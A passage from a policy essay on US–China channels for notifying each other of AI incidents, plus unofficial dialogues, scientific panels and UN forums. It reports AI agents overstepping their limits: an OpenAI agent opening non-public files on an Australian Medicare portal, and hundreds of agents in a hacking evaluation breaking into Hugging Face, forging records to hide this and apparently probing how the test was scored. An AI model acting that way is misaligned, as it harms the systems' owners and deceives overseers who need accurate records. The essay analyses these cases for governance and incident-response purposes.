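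On the Chinese side, Karson and Koh suggest the foreign ministry, which has the diplomats, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has the technical staff. CAC regulates AI and assesses the safety of models before release. They hope it could pass a notice straight to its specialists without waiting for political approval. That may be optimistic, because the Communist Party has insisted on controlling direct contacts with the United States, and CAC is also a Party body. Karson and Koh would involve CAC only as a government agency, but the same people might still ask the Party's leaders for permission.

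A workable compromise would let the duty officer confirm, without first getting permission, only that a notice has arrived and that a specialist is reading it. The Party could keep control over any reply that explains or admits something. The sender would at least know that the message had not been lost the way Norway's was in 1995.

The design divides the channel's work into three tiers. Karson and Koh draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A channel built on that distinction might work like this:

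- In quiet periods, staff exchange a weekly test message and discuss what they have learned from past incidents.
- When an event may affect the other country, the duty officer sends a notice at once, the other side confirms receipt within an hour, and a specialist replies within a day.
- In an emergency, specialists from both countries stay in contact until it is over. If nuclear command or other critical infrastructure is involved, they alert both leaders immediately, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings recommends.

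The weakest part of the design is its definition of an incident. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. This usefully excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. But it would also exclude many break-ins by AI agents, which Triolo considers a likely reason for a notice. A government that interprets a rival agent's break-in as espionage could start a crisis even if the agent damaged nothing. For the middle tier, a better test would be whether the other government might mistake the event for an attack.

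### A first notice, using the Australian case

An incident in Australia shows what such a notice could contain. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, and OpenAI had told Washington instead, American officials could have sent Beijing a first notice covering the points in this table.

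| Part of the notice | What to include | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent run by a US company opened non-public files on a named portal on 18 June | How the agent got in |
| Responsibility | Whether anyone told the agent to do this, and whether a US agency was involved | Guesses about other incidents |
| Evidence | What the company reported, and what US officials have checked | Intelligence sources |
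| Present danger | Whether the agent has stopped and whether it still has access | Details of the company's safeguards |
| Data | Which files it opened, and whether anyone has kept copies | The contents of the files |
| Request | That the portal's operators keep their records and look for related activity | A demand to inspect the portal |
| Next contact | A named official and the time of the next message | Promises about the final findings |

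The sender should write "not yet known" wherever an answer is missing. Waiting to fill in every line might delay the notice by weeks, and a wrong guess would make Beijing less likely to believe the next notice. Stating when the next message will come is useful because it gives the recipient a reason to wait before responding.

Karson and Koh do not want the channel to deal with attribution, or who is behind an incident. They are right to keep accusations out, but Beijing would care most about responsibility. The two governments could let each side describe its own part in an incident but forbid claims about the other's.

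If the American message leaves out how an AI agent broke into a Chinese government portal, the Chinese operators may not know which flaw to repair. But explaining the method might help China attack similar systems elsewhere. American officials could describe the flaw in a second message to the technical staff, after checking whether American systems have it too.

Even an excellent channel would have done little to shorten the 84-day delay. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, the first 44 to 74 days passed before the company knew, and the remaining 10 to 40 passed before it told Canberra. No government could have sent a notice in either period, because nobody outside the company knew.

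A reporting rule would shorten the second delay. If the company had to tell Washington within three days and Washington had to tell Beijing within one more, the notice would have arrived 48 to 78 days after the event. To speed up the notice much further, the company would have to find the break-in sooner. If it reviewed its agents' activity every week and the review caught the break-in, Beijing would hear within 11 days of the event.

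Governments would therefore gain more from better monitoring inside AI companies than from faster messages between capitals. The companies may resist, because reviewing the records takes work and every incident they discover brings bad publicity. Washington could make them more willing to report by promising to leave the company's name out of the first notice. The other government might still identify the company, since only a few make the most capable agents.

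### Hugging Face and the question of who did it

A company can write a notice like the Australian one only if it already knows its agent was responsible. In July 2026 nobody outside OpenAI could have written one about a much larger intrusion, and for several days OpenAI couldn't either. AI agents built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents also falsified records to hide what they had done, according to VOA.

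The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese platform, Beijing would have gone a week or more without knowing who had sent hundreds of coordinated intruders that covered their tracks. Investigators normally treat coordination and forged records as signs of a deliberate operation, but METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

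In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state to another channel. But in the first week of an incident like this one, neither government would know whether the act was hostile. So the channel has to accept unexplained events, and officials can move a case elsewhere once they know more.

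A notice that an intrusion was accidental is stronger evidence if it arrives before the other state discovers the intrusion. Suppose China initially thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and expects the United States to send a notice after 80 percent of accidents. After an attack, the United States might falsely claim an accident 40 percent of the time if China had already discovered the intrusion, but only 5 percent of the time if it hadn't, because the claim would expose the operation.

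| What Beijing sees | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|
| A notice before China discovers the intrusion | 94% |
| A notice after China discovers it | 67% |
| No notice after China discovers it | 25% |

An early notice is convincing for the reason Fearon gave: an attacker would lose something by sending it. Once the victim has found the intrusion, an attacker has little to lose by calling it an accident. In the July case, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so an explanation from Washington would have been less convincing than an early notice.

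The last row shows a danger of having a channel, because once Beijing expects notices, it will read silence as a sign of guilt. But Washington may be silent because an American company has not yet checked its records. If only 30 percent of accidents led to a notice because of such delays, the chance that an incident followed by silence was an accident would be about 54 percent, and Beijing could conclude almost nothing from the silence. The two governments should tell each other what their companies must report and how quickly, so that neither treats silence as stronger evidence than it is.

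It may also be unclear which country should send the notice. In October a research team with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. According to AFP, Tencent said it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. If one of those models had been American, Beijing would have known who ran the agents, while Washington could more easily have reached the people who understood the model. Under a simple rule, the country where the agents were running would send the first notice and could ask the other for technical help.

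The channel should carry questions as well as notices, because the victim may be the first to notice an incident. The 1971 agreement gave each side the right to ask for information. Under a similar rule, a Chinese official who discovered an intrusion like the one in July could ask CAISI to check whether any American laboratory was testing agents that week. CAISI already works with most of the companies it would need to call.

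## Unofficial dialogues, scientific panels and the United Nations

Hotlines and incident notices carry only what officials are willing to say. Private experts can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose, and international bodies can include countries that are not part of US–China talks. In diplomacy, Track I talks are between officials, Track II talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. Scientists held unofficial talks on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and people still disagree about how much those talks achieved.

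### Pugwash and the experts of 1958

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They spoke for themselves, but some advised their governments and could pass on what they heard. The meeting grew into a regular series, the Pugwash Conferences, which gave scientists the lasting contact with the other side that Bohr had lacked in 1944.

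In 1958, governments chose scientists to attend the Geneva Conference of Experts and asked them whether a monitoring network could detect secret nuclear tests. After seven weeks, delegates from four Western and four communist countries agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought it could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They also expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to look enough like explosions to need further checking. The day after the conference ended, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests and negotiate a ban, and talks opened that October.

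The experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion. American tests that autumn suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When Washington presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side refused to reopen the findings. The experts' agreement had made negotiations possible, but it also made a mistake harder to correct. Scientists who agree on a danger threshold for AI could reduce this risk by setting a date to review the threshold.

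### How much the scientists changed

In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. Few Cold War proposals can be traced so clearly from an unofficial meeting to an official letter. But the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had other reasons to agree to it, including fear after the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout.

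Informal contact also caused a misunderstanding. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between the two leaders. Khrushchev complained to Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections because he understood that Washington would settle for that number. American officials denied having offered it.

Historians argue more about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because a rival would build more missiles to overcome them. Most Soviet participants were unconvinced. Kosygin still supported missile defences when McNamara pressed him in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

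The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits scientists with helping to change Soviet minds about missile defences in the meantime. Sceptics point out that the Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and worked poorly, and that the United States had begun building its own. Both accounts fit the dates. Most likely, the scientists supplied an argument that Soviet leaders found useful once they had other reasons to want a limit.

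### What passes through the AI dialogues

The longest-running AI dialogue of this kind produces mostly definitions and background studies. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds since October 2019 between the Brookings Institution and CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. Each side has published three reports on AI terminology. Participants have also discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures. Fourteen rounds by June 2026 is about one every six months, which is often enough to build a shared vocabulary but far too infrequent to handle an incident.

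In the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant in unofficial dialogues, said that these meetings explore ideas rather than policies and that governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time to discuss one problem for a hundred hours, so they rely on outsiders to do it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, work differently because their participants sign public statements. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting. A signed statement shows a government which of its own scientists take a danger seriously, but not what the government would accept. The red lines would also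 need tests before anyone could enforce them.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cites an unnamed source who called him an important go-between who was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks. One proposal Washington had floated was that AI companies in both countries should police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

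A go-between lets a government try an idea with less embarrassment if it is refused. Suppose Washington would gain 5 units if Beijing accepted a proposal and lose 3 if Beijing refused it publicly. Washington should make the proposal openly only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above 37.5 percent. If it would lose only 0.5 from a private refusal, it should ask privately when the chance is above about 9 percent. But Beijing has less reason to believe a hint that Washington can disown, and the messenger may get the message wrong, as someone apparently did over the inspections in 1962.

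Participants at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August 2026 also discussed AI guardrails. According to Chen, the meeting is publicly known mainly because one participant, the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, mentioned it on social media. Bessent proposed the incident channel about three weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the meeting influenced him.

### Tracing an idea to an official text

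The U.S. government used experts in Track II dialogues to test ideas for resuming military talks with China, which China had cut off over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, described the process in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). She said her side floated ideas in unofficial dialogues about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took them back to formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart military talks in 2023.

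In the same report, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, makes the larger claim that the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level. Shanahan took part in such talks, so he has direct knowledge of them but also a reason to value them. The United States did not need Track II dialogue to accept the idea, since it had made its own promise in 2022. Unofficial talks could more plausibly have helped Chinese experts and officials get used to it.

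Others trace the statement to the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare that meeting, so both explanations could be true. Accounts of the meeting differ. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reported cordial talks in which both sides stressed their wish to avoid a nuclear war triggered by computers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. If the meeting went that badly, years of earlier contact help explain how the presidents could agree six months later. No published draft or memo appears to connect the private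 talks to the text, so Shanahan's claim is plausible but rests on testimony.

The evidence that the Venice statement led to the incident channel is weaker. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister already seemed serious about an emergency line for AI when they met Biden in California in 2023, almost a year before the scientists met in Venice.

### Scientific reports and safety institutes

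International bodies are better suited to spreading evidence than to carrying confidential proposals. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts write it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and about 30 governments, including China's, have nominated advisers. It summarises published research and does not recommend policies. The United States reportedly withheld its support from the 2026 edition.

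Chinese specialists use the report even when writing about relations with the United States. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes an essay by CICIR, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, that cites the report as evidence that managing AI's risks has become a global problem. A Chinese official can rely on such a report without appearing to accept an American claim.

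Government AI safety institutes know more about testing. Their international network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. Members compare ways of evaluating models and have run joint tests. China is not a member, but it has its own body, CnAISDA, whose leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, quotes him warning of "existential risks". The memo collects only encouraging statements, so it cannot show how much influence Yao has.

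Institute staff can contribute even if China does not join the network. In Geneva in 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, gave Chinese officials a long presentation on evaluating and monitoring models, Bloomberg reported. She had both technical knowledge and permission to speak for a government, a combination few Track II participants have.

### What the United Nations can carry

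The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full assessment for 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel warns that clear scientific evidence about advanced AI may come too late to act on. A yearly assessment cannot solve that problem, but it gives every member state the same starting point.

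Governments discussed the preliminary report with companies, academics and campaigners at the first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue is of limited use for deterrence. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* notes that the dialogue's launch meeting in September 2025 did not consider military AI.

The Security Council can deal with military matters and impose binding measures, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. On 23 September 2026, France convened a meeting at which company leaders and scientists briefed the Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents.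 Bessent had already proposed a similar reporting measure, notices between Washington and Beijing, three days earlier.

The briefing did give all the members some first-hand evidence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told them his team had tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked it. The team used an open Chinese model instead. This complicates the American argument that China's open models are mainly a danger.

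### Who wants which forum

The United States prefers to make its own decisions about AI. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" and offered the panel as a remedy. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said almost the same thing at the September briefing, but the Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he opposed a global regulatory scheme and wanted international bodies to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise. In February, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the General Assembly's list of panel members.

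China says it wants global rules made through the UN, where it can appeal to developing countries. It has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Roytburg says has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which supports China's complaint about chip controls. But China doesn't always favour more regulation. At a G20 meeting in early September, it joined the United States in signing principles that discourage AI-specific rules.

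Smaller countries want a say because they depend on systems made elsewhere. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* cites the panel's finding that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that many developing countries use systems they cannot inspect or audit.

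More than 20 countries have backed a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. Singapore is one of them, and a minister explained in The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) that it wants countries to agree on testing, safeguards and incident reporting without adopting identical laws. Such an agreement would suit countries that might be harmed by an AI incident but would not be warned through the US–China channel.

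### How the routes compare

| | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government talks | Fast if leaders want them | High | Depends on who attends | Can commit both states |
| Track 1.5 | Flexible | High, unless someone talks | Mixed | Officials can report back, but usually cannot commit |
| Track II | Flexible, but often only a few meetings a year | High for private talks | High | None |
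| International AI Safety Report | About yearly | None | High | None |
| Safety institutes | Months for a joint test | Some | High in testing | Advice to their own governments |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | About yearly | Little | Broad | None that binds states |
| Security Council | Fast to meet, slow to agree | Low for public briefings | Invited speakers | Binding, if no permanent member vetoes |

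The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, contrasts UN procedures from the age of telegrams with threats that now emerge at the speed of algorithms. Slow procedures are a good reason not to send urgent notices through the UN, but they matter less for a scientific assessment, which can take longer and needs the trust of many countries.

Edelman points out that intergovernmental meetings usually exclude companies, which know the most about frontier models. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap". She would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies who are in regular touch with outside specialists. Track 1.5 meetings could help find those specialists before an emergency.

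### Powerless experts, official lines and leaked secrets

The most obvious weakness of unofficial talks is that participants cannot make commitments for their governments. Scott Kennedy, who runs such talks for a Washington think tank, told KPBS that they can buy time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants say the Trump administration gives them less attention than earlier ones did. Edelman replies that Track II should contribute better ideas, not claim better access. That is a reasonable defence of talks on definitions or procedures, which officials can use later, but a weak defence of relying on them in a crisis. The analyst Kendra Schaefer, on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, suggests that after a major incident Beijing might close itself off instead of sharing what happened, and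 private experts could do little to change that.

Critics also doubt that Chinese participants speak freely. In 1961, American senators' staff similarly portrayed Pugwash as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. An expert who repeats the official line can still help others learn what Beijing will tolerate, but ten experts repeating it provide no more evidence than one. Shanahan says Chinese participants have begun to admit that their country is behind in some areas. These admissions sound more candid than propaganda, though they could also support a request for better chips. American participants have interests too, particularly if they work for AI companies or hope to return to government.

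The last objection is that experts may give away know-how. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say that AI talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They meant this as an argument for talks, but it could also lead Beijing to refuse them. Experts could lower the risk of giving away know-how by not discussing successful attack methods, as Knight and Singer suggest.

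Such limits also reduce what the talks can achieve, because the people who know most about recent failures work inside companies and have the most to hide. Xiao says direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become harder, and some worry that taking part could keep them from being able to travel or work abroad. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. A neutral venue might help with visas and publicity, but researchers would still need a clear promise from their own governments that attending would not count against them.
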